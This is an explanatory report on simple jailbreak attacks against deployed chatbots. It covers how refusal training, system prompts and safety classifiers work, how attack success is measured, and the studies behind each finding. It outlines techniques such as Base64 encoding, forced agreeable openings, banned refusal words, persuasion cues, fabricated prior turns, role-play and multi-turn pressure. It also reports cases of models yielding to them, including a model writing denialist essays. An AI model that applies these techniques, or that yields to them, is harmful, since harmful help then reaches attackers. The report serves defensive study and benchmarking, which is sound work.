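# Simple Prompt Attacks on Deployed AI Models: Learned Biases, Gaps in Refusal Training, Weaknesses Opened by Updates, and Continuous Monitoring

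## How deployed models are trained to refuse, and what a prompt attack is

Chatbots such as Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text piece by piece by predicting what should come next. The companies that build these models try to stop them from helping with things such as cyberattacks, weapons and child abuse. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets it to do what the company tried to prevent. Some jailbreaks need complex tools, such as a second AI model that keeps rewriting the request until something works. Others, called simple prompt attacks, use ordinary text that anyone can type into a chat window, without access to the model's internals or an automated search.

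Developers acknowledge that they have not managed to prevent such attacks. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), which announced two new versions of Claude, that it is likely impossible to prevent every universal jailbreak, meaning a single technique that works across a wide range of harmful requests. Such attacks are hard to prevent largely because of how models learn to refuse requests.

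### How a model learns to refuse

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model predicts the next piece of text in an enormous collection of documents. After each round of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, to make later predictions slightly better. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the data for Fable 5 included public web pages, other public and private datasets, and text generated by other models. Pretraining produces a text predictor with very broad knowledge, some of it dangerous. Given a question, it may answer or it may continue with more questions, because documents contain both patterns.

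Post-training turns the predictor into an assistant by adjusting the same weights on a much smaller, more carefully chosen set of examples. People or other AI models compare several answers, and training makes the preferred kind more probable. Refusal training is the part of post-training that covers harmful requests, for which the preferred answer is a refusal.

Refusal is a learned tendency. Training makes the opening words of a refusal very probable after text that resembles the harmful examples, and changing the text can change those probabilities. The model contains no code that checks requests against a list. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), a study of models that are now long out of date, gives a mild example. GPT-4 declined to say which tools are needed to cut down a stop sign, but the same model listed them when the question came with a short extra instruction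 about the form of the answer.

Developers can also leave out the safeguards that make a model refuse. For some tests, Anthropic used a "helpful-only" version of the new model, which had all the dangerous knowledge but not the harmlessness safeguards, because refusals would have hidden what the model could do. Even this version showed some inclination to refuse, or to do poor work, on a small fraction of harmful biology tasks, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that refusal can simply be switched on or off.

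In a test separate from its jailbreak testing, Anthropic sent its models single harmful requests in seven languages and across 16 policy areas, and counted how often the answer gave no help with the harm. Fable 5 scored 96.94% when tested without any standing instructions, which means that about three in a hundred harmful requests got some help. Mythos 5, which has the same weights but lacks some of Fable 5's outer safeguards, scored 97.09%, a difference within the margin of error. The added safeguards therefore contributed little on this test, and the score mostly reflects what the model learned in training.

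### One request on its way through a deployed system

A person using a chatbot interacts with more than a model. Suppose someone opens the Claude app, picks Fable 5 and asks for help with some code.

The system places a system prompt before the user's question. This prompt contains standing instructions from the developer or from a company that has built a product on the model. The model receives the instructions and the question together, as text. With the app's system prompt in place, Fable 5's harmless-response rate rose from 96.94% to 98.51%, but the share of acceptable requests it refused also rose, from 0.01% to 0.49%. Developers also use the system prompt for quick fixes. Anthropic's reviewers found that the model gave specific guidance on illegal drugs, including doses, when a user framed the request as harm reduction. The company tightened the system prompt before release and left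 the training fix for later models. A business that uses the model through Anthropic's programming interface and writes its own system prompt does not get the system prompt fix.

The next layer is the safety classifier, a separate and usually smaller model that reads requests or answers and blocks those it classifies as harmful. The classic arrangement uses one classifier for the request and another for the answer. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the company's first system of this type cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. But because the answer classifier did not see the request, it could miss a harmful answer about "food flavorings" when the user had set up that phrase as code for chemical reagents.

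Anthropic therefore replaced the pair with a classifier that reads each answer together with the request behind it. Running this classifier on every exchange would have taken a lot of compute, so the design in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) has two steps. A probe, which is a classifier that uses very little compute, checks the model's internal activations, the intermediate numbers the model already computes as it processes text. The probe flags about 5.5% of exchanges, according to United Nations University's *From Catching Bad Words to Understanding Bad Intent*, and passes them to the more capable classifier. The final decision combines both scores, with slightly more weight on the probe's. Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards follow this design, so the separate input and output checks have partly merged into a single check on the whole exchange.

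If the classifiers flag our user's question, the app hands it to an older and less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, and tells the user so. The programming interface instead blocks the request by default and gives a reason. Anthropic set the classifiers to trigger on many requests that are probably innocent, a buffer it calls a safety margin. At launch, they intervened in just under 5% of sessions. The later Fable 5.1 also has a wide margin, although Anthropic says its safeguards produce fewer false alarms than Fable 5's did at launch.

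The last layer works after the conversation ends. Anthropic keeps all Fable 5 traffic for 30 days to look for new jailbreaks and for attacks spread over many separate requests, none of which looks suspicious on its own.

### Jailbreaks, prompt injection and attacks on the weights

Wei and colleagues define a jailbreak attack as submitting a modified prompt P′ to try to get an on-topic response to P, a prompt that asks for something the model has learned to avoid. The attacker works through the chat interface and cannot see the weights or the training data. If the attacker chooses each P′ based on the model's earlier answers, the attack is adaptive. The researchers sorted outcomes into refusals, on-topic answers and unclear cases. They did not grade answers for quality or accuracy, so a wrong or useless answer still counted as a successful jailbreak if it was on topic.

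Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, though people often confuse the two. In a prompt injection, the attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a code file. For example, an assistant summarising a page might find a line telling it to forward the user's messages to a stranger. The user has asked for nothing harmful and is usually the victim, whereas in a jailbreak the user is normally the attacker. The defences also differ, because a system guarding against injection has to keep the user's instructions separate from text in the documents it reads. Anthropic tests resistance to each attack separately, and a good result on one is weak evidence of a good result on the other.

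Unlike a prompt attack, which leaves the model unchanged, an attack on the weights produces a different model. Someone who has downloaded an open model, or who can use a developer's customisation service, can train the model further on examples in which it complies with requests it would otherwise refuse. This weakens or removes its refusals, so a direct request is then enough. The attack requires access, data and some technical skill.

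### Attack success rate

The usual measure of a jailbreak is its attack success rate, the share of attempts that a human or machine judge counts as having produced a harmful answer. The rate means little unless we also know how many tries the attacker had and what the judge counted as harmful.

Suppose an attack prompt works on 5% of tries. If an attacker sends it twenty times and each try is independent, the chance that every try fails is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one success is about 64%. Two testers could therefore correctly report 5% and 64% for the same prompt on the same model, if one measures success per try and the other measures success within twenty tries.

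Assuming that tries are independent can overstate how often repeated tries succeed. If the prompt always works for 5 harmful requests out of 100 and never for the other 95, then trying it twenty times on each request still yields a 5% success rate. The one-try success rate alone isn't enough to distinguish this case from independent tries. An attacker who learns from each failure and rewrites the prompt can exceed both estimates.

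The tests of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards that Anthropic published in June 2026 show how far results can spread.

| Attacker | Means | Result |
|---|---|---|
| An outside partner | Single harmful requests, with and without 30 publicly known jailbreaks | The model complied with 0% |
| Public bug bounty, run on Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, without heavy automation and without rewinding after a block | Two successes, each limited to one task |
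| Anthropic's own automated attacker | Up to 400 turns per run, with rewinding | 5% of tasks completed |
| UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body | Manual and automated methods, plus cybersecurity experts | Within hours, a jailbreak that drew answers to single offensive questions |

Only two of the bounty's attempts succeeded, a rate of 0.002%. The institute's testers found a weakness on the first day, and with about two more days they could sometimes push the model through several steps of an attack, though not reliably through a complete one. The institute warned against using its time and effort to judge how strong the safeguards are, since it had to adapt its methods to a new kind of test. Even so, its result is more informative than the bounty's success rate for anyone worried about a determined attacker.

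### Past the model or past the classifier

A prompt attack that gets past the model's own refusal can still fail, because a separate classifier checks the exchange and can block the answer. Refusal happens inside the model the user is talking to, so wording, persistence and context can all affect it. An attacker who wants forbidden help with hacking has to get past both the refusal and the classifier. Fable 5's new classifiers cover cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, attempts to copy the model's abilities, and the development of rival frontier models. They leave out many other requests that a developer might want its model to decline, and on subjects that no classifier covers, the model's refusal is nearly the only defense.

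A public dispute in June 2026 was about this difference. Shortly after Fable 5's release on June 9, Pliny the Liberator, a pseudonymous researcher well known for jailbreaking new models, announced on X that they had "liberated" it. Pliny described a sophisticated method built on multiple AI agents, so this was not a simple prompt attack. According to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, Pliny claimed to have extracted useful information on cybersecurity, chemistry, explosives and psychological manipulation. Pliny also posted screenshots and what they said was the model's system prompt.

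Anthropic told SecurityWeek that this was not a jailbreak of Fable 5's safety systems, because a true jailbreak would have to bypass the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a bioweapon or a sophisticated cyberattack. It said Pliny had coaxed the model into continuing after it refused, which is a known limitation of nearly all language models and leaves the separate classifiers running. The company added that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5, that the rest contained only general information that was already public, and that a wider review of recent usage had found no successful circumvention that produced dangerous content. The security expert Bruce Schneier was unpersuaded, writing in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Model Jailbroken Within Days* (2026) that the restriction against cyberattacks "was bypassed within days."

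Part of this disagreement is about what "jailbreak" means. Wei and colleagues count any on-topic answer to a request that the model should refuse as a success, regardless of the answer's value. Anthropic's reply required serious harm, but by June 30 the company's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defined jailbreaks simply as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards. It sorted them into minor, narrow harmful and universal jailbreaks, and classed every Fable 5 jailbreak reported by then as minor. This usage is better because it lets us accept that Pliny got past some safeguard while leaving open how much that mattered.

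The factual part is harder to settle. Screenshots can show that a model answered, but they are poor evidence that the answer would help an attacker. They are also poor evidence of which model wrote it, because Fable 5 hands flagged requests to Opus 4.8. Anthropic's review of its own usage rests on logs that outsiders cannot inspect. The leaked system prompt is weak evidence either way, since Anthropic publishes its system prompts and does not treat their disclosure as a cybersecurity risk. The best evidence that someone could bypass the safeguards to get offensive cybersecurity answers came from the UK institute, and Anthropic had published it on launch day.

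A second report that month concerned a much simpler technique. Researchers at Amazon had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* described the method as essentially asking the model to read a specific codebase and fix any flaws in it. The finding led to a temporary suspension of the model. The request did get past the classifiers, but it reached only the safety margin, the range of probably harmless work that they also block. All eight other models that Anthropic tested, including its small Claude Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic has since drafted a severity scale with its partners, under which a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools scores zero, even if it defeats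 the safeguard completely.

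## The kinds of simple prompt attack

Amazon's researchers got past Fable 5's classifiers with what looked like an ordinary coding request. In other simple prompt attacks, the user may invent a character for the model to play, claim to be a doctor, or write the question in a cipher. Prompts that look alike can work for different reasons, so it helps to sort attacks by the weakness they exploit, which is what a developer has to fix.

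### Three kinds of weakness

Some attacks exploit a learned bias, a tendency the model picked up in training that a prompt can use to get past its refusals. Models tend to follow instructions, continue in the style of the preceding text, and yield to some of the pressures that work on people, such as a claim of authority. Developers can't just train these tendencies away, because a model that stopped following instructions would be useless.

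Other attacks use gaps left by refusal training. Developers can train a model on only a limited number of harmful requests, which won't cover every form a request can take. A model that refuses a question in plain English may answer the same question when it is translated into a rare language, encoded or, in some cases, rephrased in the past tense.

The remaining attacks exploit temporary weaknesses created by a change to the system, such as a new model version, a rewritten system prompt, a retuned classifier or a newly connected tool.

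An attack can belong to more than one of these classes. Suppose a publisher runs a chatbot trained never to reveal the murderer in its new crime novel. A reader writes to it in Welsh, says she is the book's editor, and asks for the murderer's name. Her claim to be the editor exploits the model's tendency to defer to authority. Her use of Welsh exploits a gap in the refusal training, if all the examples about protecting the ending were in English. A tester can check each weakness separately by sending the same request in English, then asking the question in Welsh without the claim. If the chatbot refuses both but reveals the name when the claim and the Welsh are combined, the attack depends on both weaknesses, and fixing either one would stop it.

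Now suppose that the chatbot's original training did include Welsh, so in March it refuses the reader's message. An update in April uses only English examples, and the same message now gets the chatbot to name the murderer. In June the publisher restores the Welsh examples, and the message stops working. The message exploits a bias and a gap, as before, but nobody could tell from its wording that it worked only between April and June, because the update determined when those weaknesses were open. To identify this kind of weakness, a tester has to run the same prompt before and after the change.

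Changing a model's settings can also open a weakness, without any further training. Help Net Security's *Frontier AI models collapse under multi-turn AI attacks, Cisco finds* (2026) describes Cisco's tests of 15 commercial models. Attacks spread over several turns succeeded 88% of the time against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast with reasoning turned off, and about half as often with it on. A company that turned reasoning off to save money would therefore reopen a weakness.

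### Competing objectives and mismatched generalization

Learned biases and training gaps roughly match two failures that Wei and colleagues described in 2023 in trying to explain why refusal training breaks down.

They called one failure "competing objectives". Training rewards a chatbot for several things, including predicting text well, following instructions and refusing harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt that makes refusing conflict with the other goals. In the stop sign example, the extra instruction was to begin the answer with a cheerful phrase of agreement. The researchers think GPT-4 produced the phrase because the instruction looked harmless, and training penalizes a model for refusing harmless instructions. The most probable continuation was then the answer itself, they think, because text in the pretraining data that begins so agreeably almost never turns into a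 refusal.

To test this explanation, they replaced the cheerful phrase with a plain greeting. The attack's success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%. The set had only 32 harmful prompts, so this was a drop from seven successes to two, which is weak evidence by itself. A second test also supported the explanation. Rules that banned common refusal words worked on 25% of the prompts, while the reversed rules worked on none.

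The other failure, mismatched generalization, occurs when pretraining has given the model an ability that refusal training did not cover. For instance, GPT-4 had learned to read Base64, a standard way of rewriting data as letters, digits and symbols, but its refusal training probably contained no harmful requests written that way. The researchers inferred this, since OpenAI does not publish its training data. When attacked with Base64, GPT-4 gave on-topic answers to 34% of the harmful prompts. The older and weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo answered only 3%, mostly because it couldn't make sense of the text. A more capable model can therefore be easier to attack, because each new ability may come with a new gap in refusal training.

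Wei and colleagues' categories do not match the three classes exactly. Learned biases are broader than competing objectives because they include giving way to flattery or false authority, which no developer sets as an objective. Their scheme also has no category for weaknesses that a change opens. They collected all their data on each model within six days to keep updates from affecting the results. That was sensible for their purpose, but they could not see a weakness appear or disappear.

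Their strongest attacks mixed both failures. One that combined the fixed opening, the ban on refusal words and Base64 succeeded on 56% of prompts against GPT-4, although none of the three parts had exceeded 34% alone. Overlap between classes is therefore common among the attacks that matter most, and later classifications disagree about how to handle it. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) keeps the two failures, adds a "lack of robustness" and puts combinations in a class of mixed attacks. *A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal and colleagues, 2026) assigns every prompt to exactly one category. This suits a benchmark, because different testers will count the same attacks in the same way. It is less useful for repair work, because a tester who had to file the Welsh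 message under one heading would tell the publisher about only one of its two weaknesses.

Other classifications sort attacks by technique. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) lists seven families and treats persuasion as one of them, separate from encoding and from conflicting goals. *Anyone Can Jailbreak* (Mustafa, Ye and colleagues, 2025) sorts attacks by what the user does, such as setting up a fictional world, posing as an expert or escalating over several turns. These labels are useful for describing an attack because they require no knowledge of how the model was trained. They are less helpful for fixing it, since posing as an expert might exploit deference to authority in one model and a shortage of training examples of that approach in another.

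### FAR.AI's building blocks

*AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, divides jailbreaks into 67 building blocks of four kinds to generate attacks in bulk.

| Kind | Number | Role in the attack | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core strategy | 23 | Carries the harmful request and can work alone | A technical document with a missing part for the model to fill in |
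| Augmentation | 21 | Supports the request without containing it | A persona, a false claim of authority, or invented earlier turns in which the model complied |
| Transformation | 17 | Changes the form of the content | An encoding, or a picture of the words |
| Follow-up | 6 | Adds a fixed message after the model's first answer | A request for more detail |

The blocks act on five layers of input. The system prompt carries more weight with a model than the user's messages do. The message history holds earlier turns, which an attacker may be able to fabricate. The user prompt usually contains the harmful request. The tools layer consists of tool descriptions and results, which models sometimes treat as more authoritative than the user. Follow-up turns come after the model's first answer. Someone using an ordinary chat window controls only the user prompt and the follow-ups, but a programmer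 may be able to control all five layers.

A few dozen blocks yield an enormous number of attacks because each augmentation can be on or off independently of the others. The 21 augmentations can be combined in 2^21 ways, or about 2.1 million. Multiplying by the 23 core strategies gives about 48 million. An attack may also use one of the 17 transformations or none, which multiplies the total by 18, and one of the six follow-ups or none, which multiplies it by 7, giving about 6 billion. Many of these combinations make no sense, but Timm and colleagues count more than 100 million that do. A developer can't test them all, let alone write a training example for each.

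None of the four kinds corresponds to a single weakness. For example, a false claim of authority and a set of invented earlier turns are both augmentations, but the first exploits the model's deference and the second its tendency to continue a pattern. The four kinds are useful for deciding what to test, but classifying attacks by weakness better explains why an attack worked.

Most of the blocks came from published research, code repositories and online forums. FAR.AI's researchers usually rewrote what they found, because they expected developers to have patched any exact prompt that had circulated widely. In their experience, the underlying mechanism still works in a newly written prompt. They did not publish a comparison of old and rewritten prompts, so the size of the effect is unknown. If they are right, patching a well-known prompt does little to stop rewritten versions of it.

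### What it costs to break a commercial model

In July 2026, FAR.AI reported testing four leading models with a sample of these attacks. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester designed another 500. The researchers sent each attack as a single user message, sometimes with a fixed follow-up. They left out adaptive attacks, which cost more to run. Their search was automated, but the attacks it produced were static, so anyone who obtains a working one can reuse it without searching.

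The attacks were tested on 360 harmful requests, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological/nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. An attack counted as a universal jailbreak if it worked on at least 75% of the requests in one domain. To save money, the researchers first tried each attack on eight requests per domain. They tried those that worked on at least half of these on 24 more, and used the full set only for attacks that also passed this second round. Three automated judges had to agree that an answer was compliant, relevant and specific enough to be harmful. Compared with human labels, the judges missed 23.6% of real successes and wrongly counted 2.3% of failures as successes, so the true number of jailbreaks may be higher than reported.

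| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert-designed attacks | Average cost of finding one at random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 (SpaceXAI) | 63 | 385 | about $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro (Google DeepMind) | 18 | 231 | about $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 (Anthropic) | 0 | 0 | none found; at least $14,200 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 0 | 0 | none found; at least $14,200 |

The average cost is the money spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (FAR.AI, 2026) reports an average of only $24 for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain. FAR.AI also estimated what a single attacker would spend by screening attacks cheaply and then confirming the promising ones on about a hundred requests. Depending on the domain, the estimate was $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini. Both measures depend on the attacker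 having FAR.AI's toolkit, so they are better for comparing models than for predicting what an attacker would actually spend.

The $14,200 for the two strongest models is a statistical lower bound on the cost of a universal jailbreak. The bound holds because, if a search finds nothing, we can be 95% confident that the expected number of finds was no more than about three. It applies only to attacks drawn from this pool. The UK AI Security Institute, which could adapt its methods during its search, had found a jailbreak for Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards within hours.

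Gemini's result shows how much the wording of a request can matter. When the researchers sent it the 360 requests ten times each without a jailbreak, it gave a harmful answer to only one of them. Yet nearly half of the expert's attacks were universal in at least one domain. The expert mostly exploited the same weak points as the random search. The two methods' success rates had a correlation of 0.93 across the ten combinations of model and domain for Grok and Gemini.

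Outer safeguards seem to explain part of the difference between models. Gemini's API blocked almost all the plain biology requests before the model generated anything, but none of the cyber or explosives requests. Grok's API showed a similar pattern. In the estimates for a single attacker, biology was the only domain where neither Gemini nor Grok had a universal jailbreak. Blocking at this stage can't be the whole explanation, though, because OpenAI's API blocked hardly any of the plain chemistry requests and GPT-5.6 Sol still had no universal jailbreak in chemistry.

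These findings all come from two test periods in June and July, and the weak points can differ between versions, as they did between Grok 4.3 and 4.5.

### When an attack makes a model safer

FAR.AI tested commercial models on a few extreme subjects. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, 2026) reports the broadest recent figures for open-weight models, which anyone can download. MLCommons, a consortium that develops AI benchmarks, sent eight models 264 harmful requests in 11 categories, then sent the same requests rewritten with known jailbreak techniques. Each test was one message and one answer. The share of unsafe answers rose from 11.08% for the original requests to 18.65% for the rewritten ones.

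The average combines very different results. The share of unsafe answers rose by about 21 percentage points for the three smallest models and by 3.3 points for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B, but it fell for Gemma 4 31B, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi K2.6.

An attack can make a model appear safer in at least three ways. The model may have learned to recognize the form of the jailbreak and refuse any request in that form. It may fail to decode or follow the altered request and reply with something harmless. Or it may give a harmful answer in a form that the automated judge can't read, so the judge marks it as safe. The benchmark's results do not show which of these happened.

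Wei and colleagues saw the first two in 2023. All the role-play attacks they tried on Claude v1.3 failed, but the model also refused a harmless question in the same wrapping, which suggests it was reacting to the role-play itself. When they used ROT13, a letter-substitution cipher, 91% of Claude's replies were unclear, meaning neither a refusal nor an on-topic answer. Even so, at least one of the attacks they tried worked for each of the 32 harmful prompts.

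Suppose a model gives unsafe answers to 12 of 100 plain requests, but to only 5 when the same requests are wrapped in a jailbreak, because it recognizes the jailbreak and refuses most requests that contain it. An attacker can still send the plain requests and get the 12 unsafe answers. The lower rate shows that the model resists this jailbreak, but it isn't evidence that the model has become harder to misuse.

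Role-play and templates drew unsafe answers 35.7% of the time, and wrappers that put the request in a structured format did so 32.8% of the time. The other categories in the results, including encodings, direct orders to ignore the rules and small changes of wording, had rates between 12.0% and 14.9%. Role-play mainly exploits learned biases, while a strange format may exploit a bias, a gap in refusal training or both. Mustafa and colleagues reported in 2025 that posing as an expert no longer worked on the newest models and that developers had made significant fixes against fictional role-play. But role-play still often works, at least on the open models of 2026.

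The benchmark probably understates the importance of learned biases, because it follows an earlier taxonomy by Maple and colleagues that excludes attacks relying mainly on social engineering. The testers also had to drop their only attack based on deceptive framing because of a problem with the automated judge.

Attacks had the largest effect on subjects that models normally refuse most reliably. For violent crime, the rate of unsafe answers rose from 1.56% on plain requests to 16.67% under attack. For sexual content, it fell from 20.31% to 17.67%. A model's record on plain requests is thus a poor guide to how it will do under attack.

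The exact percentages are not very reliable. On a set of answers that people had also labeled, the judge marked 16.4% of the unsafe answers as safe and 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. At those error rates, the measured share of unsafe answers across the benchmark would have been at least 37.9%. It was lower, so most of the benchmark's answers must have been easier to judge than the labeled ones, but the remaining error is unknown. The differences between attack types are large enough that they are probably real, though a gap of 3.3 points for a single model may not be.

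Tests that stop after one message also rank models differently from tests that continue the conversation. In the Cisco study, single-message attacks on Claude models succeeded at rates in the low single digits, while attacks over several turns succeeded 11% to 16% of the time. Gemini 3 Pro's rate rose from about 18% to 73%. Amazon's Nova 2 Lite did better against the longer attacks. Its single-message rate was relatively high, but its multi-turn rate of about 8% was the lowest of all 15 models. Cisco sells AI security products, so it has an interest in alarming results, but that would not explain why Nova 2 Lite did better on the harder test. A buyer who compared these models only on single messages could easily have rejected the one most resistant to multi-turn attacks.

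## Attacks that use a model's learned biases

The reader who told the publisher's chatbot that she was the book's editor was counting on the model to defer to her. That deference is a learned bias. Researchers use "bias" to mean a model's tendency to produce text that fits what came before, its tendency to agree with or please the user, or its unequal treatment of social groups. These biases come from different parts of training, so fixing one may not affect the others.

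### Text that fits the context

The first bias comes from pretraining. In the books, websites and forum posts that models learn from, people tend to do what experts tell them, return favors and continue what they have started. A prompt that cites an expert, mentions a favor or builds on an earlier answer can therefore make a compliant answer more probable, even if it gives no reason to comply.

Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2025), in *Call Me A Jerk*, tested this with seven principles of persuasion from social psychology. They asked GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, either to insult the user or to explain how to make lidocaine, a regulated anesthetic. They paired each persuasive prompt with a control prompt of similar length and tone that lacked the persuasive cue. Across 28,000 conversations, compliance rose from 33.3% with the control prompts to 72.0% with persuasion. When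 they added more insults and drugs, the average rise shrank to about 28 percentage points. In a pilot on the larger GPT-4o, persuasion helped in only half of the conversations, because in the rest the model already complied or refused almost every time.

In *Persuading Large Language Models to Comply with Objectionable Requests*, Meincke, Shapiro and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter version on three newer models that reason before they answer: Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3 Flash. They asked only for help making regulated substances, one from each of six categories. Over 126,000 conversations, persuasion raised compliance from 35.3% to 51.3%. Dolan reports in *Human psychology tricks can bypass AI safety guardrails* (2026) that both figures count partial instructions as compliance.

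| Principle | Cue in the prompt | 2025, lidocaine request: control / persuasive | 2026, three models: control / persuasive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | An expert makes or backs the request | 4.7% / 95.2% | 25% / 35% |
| Commitment | An easier, related request comes first | 0.7% / 100% | 47% / 83% |
| Liking | Praise for the model | 99.9% / 99.6% | 19% / 26% |
| Reciprocity | A favor done for the model | 85.4% / 92.3% | 24% / 31% |
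| Scarcity | A time limit | 47.9% / 77.0% | 54% / 63% |
| Social proof | A claim that others do the same | 1.0% / 17.5% | 57% / 76% |
| Unity | A shared identity or family tie | 29.6% / 54.2% | 23% / 45% |

Commitment had by far the largest effect in 2026. The average rise for the other six principles was about 12 points. The researchers picked substances that the models sometimes refused and sometimes helped with. This is a sensible way to detect an effect, but it doesn't show whether persuasion works on requests that a model reliably refuses.

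Wording that contained no persuasion affected compliance even more. For lidocaine, compliance with the 2025 control prompts ranged from 0.7% to 99.9%. The 2026 control for commitment was, in the published example, only the question, and the models complied with this control 47% of the time. They complied less often with the persuasive prompts for authority, liking, reciprocity and unity, which surrounded the question with a scene or other extra text. The persuasive cue increased compliance compared with similar text that lacked it, but an attacker would have done better to ask the question alone.

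*Exploiting Synergistic Cognitive Biases to Bypass Safety in LLMs* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks based on cognitive biases, which are systematic errors of judgment such as anchoring, where people rely too heavily on the first information they get. Requests that used a single bias had limited and inconsistent success, so the researchers trained a model to rewrite harmful requests using combinations of biases. Their method is therefore not a simple prompt attack. It succeeded 60.1% of the time on average across 30 models, none newer than 2025. An older method that only paraphrases requests persuasively averaged 31.6%, but its success rate was 7.5% on GPT-4o, 5% on GPT-4.1 and 0% on three of OpenAI's small reasoning models. The training rewarded any rewrite that got past the target models and kept the request's intent, so some of the new method's success may come from disguising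 requests rather than from exploiting biases.

*Intrinsic Model Weaknesses* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) tested attacks inspired by priming, in which earlier material affects the response to what follows, and by two other psychological effects. The attacks succeeded every time on several open models and at least 95% of the time on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 and Claude 3.5, all models from 2024. Yang and colleagues succeeded 49.5% of the time on GPT-4o, using a model they had trained for the purpose. The two teams used different sets of harmful requests, so the figures don't show that priming is twice as effective.

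A model's tendency to stay consistent can also work against an attacker, because a refusal in the conversation makes another refusal more probable. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (Jordan, 2026) cites a study in which attack success fell from 54.7% to 6.6% when the model's first reply was a refusal. Conversations that open with a refusal probably contain more blatant requests, which would account for some of the drop. But researchers have reduced attack success by inserting made-up refusals into the conversation, which suggests that the refusals themselves have an effect. An attacker can avoid this effect by opening a new chat.

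An innocent opening question can hurt the attacker's chances. In Jordan's tests of nine models in August 2026, answering a neutral factual question first made every model less likely to give a harsh opinion on the same topic, by about 18 points on average. Commitment may work only when the earlier request closely resembles the later one.

### Agreeing with the user

Post-training adds a second bias, because the people who compare answers tend to prefer ones that are polite, cooperative and in line with their own views. This leads to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or tell them what they want to hear, even when the users are wrong. *LLM-Based Persuasion Enables Guardrail Override in Frontier LLMs* (Nogueira, Almeida and colleagues, 2026) cites studies from 2022 and 2023 that established the effect, and later work that traced it to training objectives rewarding agreement. An update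 can make sycophancy worse, as happened with GPT-4o in April 2025.

After a model refuses a request, an attacker can exploit its sycophancy by insisting, claiming expertise or complaining that the refusal is unfair. Several studies cited in *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) found that models become more sycophantic when the user sounds certain or claims a role that carries authority.

Nogueira and colleagues tested what argument can achieve by having one model argue with another for five turns. The attacking model played a user who wanted a persuasive essay against an established fact, such as evolution or the safety of vaccines, and brought a new argument each turn. The researchers ran every attacker-target pairing of Claude Opus 4.7, Qwen3.5-397B and Grok 4.20 ten times on each of six topics, for a total of 540 conversations. As the target, Opus wrote the essay most often, in 51% of conversations,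 compared with 24% for Qwen and 11% for Grok. When the attacker was another copy of Opus, the rate was 65%. The attack was adaptive, but a patient person could type much the same arguments.

Sycophancy explains only part of this result. The attacking models had instructions to recast the essay as the words of a fictional character if the other model kept refusing, and Grok, the weakest attacker, rarely did so. Results also varied widely by topic. Creationist essays appeared in 53 of 90 conversations and Holocaust denial in only one, although some attacking models were unwilling to argue for Holocaust denial. In at least five conversations about climate change, Opus wrote the denialist essay but kept a note calling it one-sided, despite repeated demands to remove the note.

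Flattery had surprisingly little effect in the 2026 persuasion study. It raised compliance by only seven points, and the models' written reasoning sometimes included remarks that the user was trying to flatter them. Meincke and Shapiro told Dolan that compliance rates drop sharply when a model detects a persuasion tactic. They had to hide the time limit in a long list of dull technical details to get newer models to respond to time pressure.

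Developers can also train models to resist persuasion. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes a method that first trains the model on examples of how people with different personalities resist persuasion, then rewards it for keeping its position on topics where it began with a strong view. This should make argument less effective as an attack, but the model might also keep strong views that are wrong.

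### Unequal treatment of social groups

Models also respond differently depending on which social group a prompt names. Pretraining text contains many stereotypes, and safety training then teaches models to take special care with some groups. Outsiders can't tell how much each stage contributes, because developers reveal little about their training data. An attacker can exploit these differences in response by claiming to belong to a certain group or by choosing which group to target.

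Lee and Seong (2024), in *BiasJailbreak*, tested prompts that asked for fiction on a harmful subject and differed only in the group the user claimed to belong to. GPT-4o complied 54.7% of the time when the group was marginalized and 41.9% when it was privileged. The other eight models they compared, all from 2024 or earlier, also complied more often when the group was marginalized.

Lee and Seong counted an answer as a jailbreak largely when it lacked a standard refusal phrase, which is a poor test. In *Understanding Large Language Model Vulnerabilities to Social Bias Attacks*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) tried to get older models to produce prejudiced text and measured success both by refusal phrases and by GPT-4's judgment. In one test on race, 80% of Llama 2 7B's answers contained no refusal phrase, yet GPT-4 judged only 11% to be biased. Lee and Seong's rates are therefore probably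 too high for both kinds of user, and the gap between the two rates is more informative than either rate.

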